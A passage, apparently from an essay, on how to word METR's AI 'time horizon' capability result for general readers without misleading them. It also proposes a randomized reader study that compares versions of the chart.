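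> "On self-contained software tasks that a computer can check, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time when the task takes a skilled person five hours. The data are consistent with a figure anywhere from two to twenty hours."

This wording avoids the phrase "time horizon", so it doesn't suggest that the AI works alone for five hours, but it's too long for most headlines. The shortest accurate version might be "AI has even odds on five-hour coding tasks", which keeps the 50% success threshold and the reference to coding but leaves out the confidence interval.

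Researchers could test these changes fairly cheaply by randomly showing people METR's original time-horizon chart, the chart with a fuller title, or the chart with a list of what it doesn't show. They would then ask questions that METR has already answered, such as whether a two-hour horizon means that AI can do any two-hour task, so they wouldn't have to guess what a fair reader should conclude. They should count mistakes in both directions, since a caveat that stops enthusiasts from reading too much into the chart might also lead sceptics to dismiss the trend.
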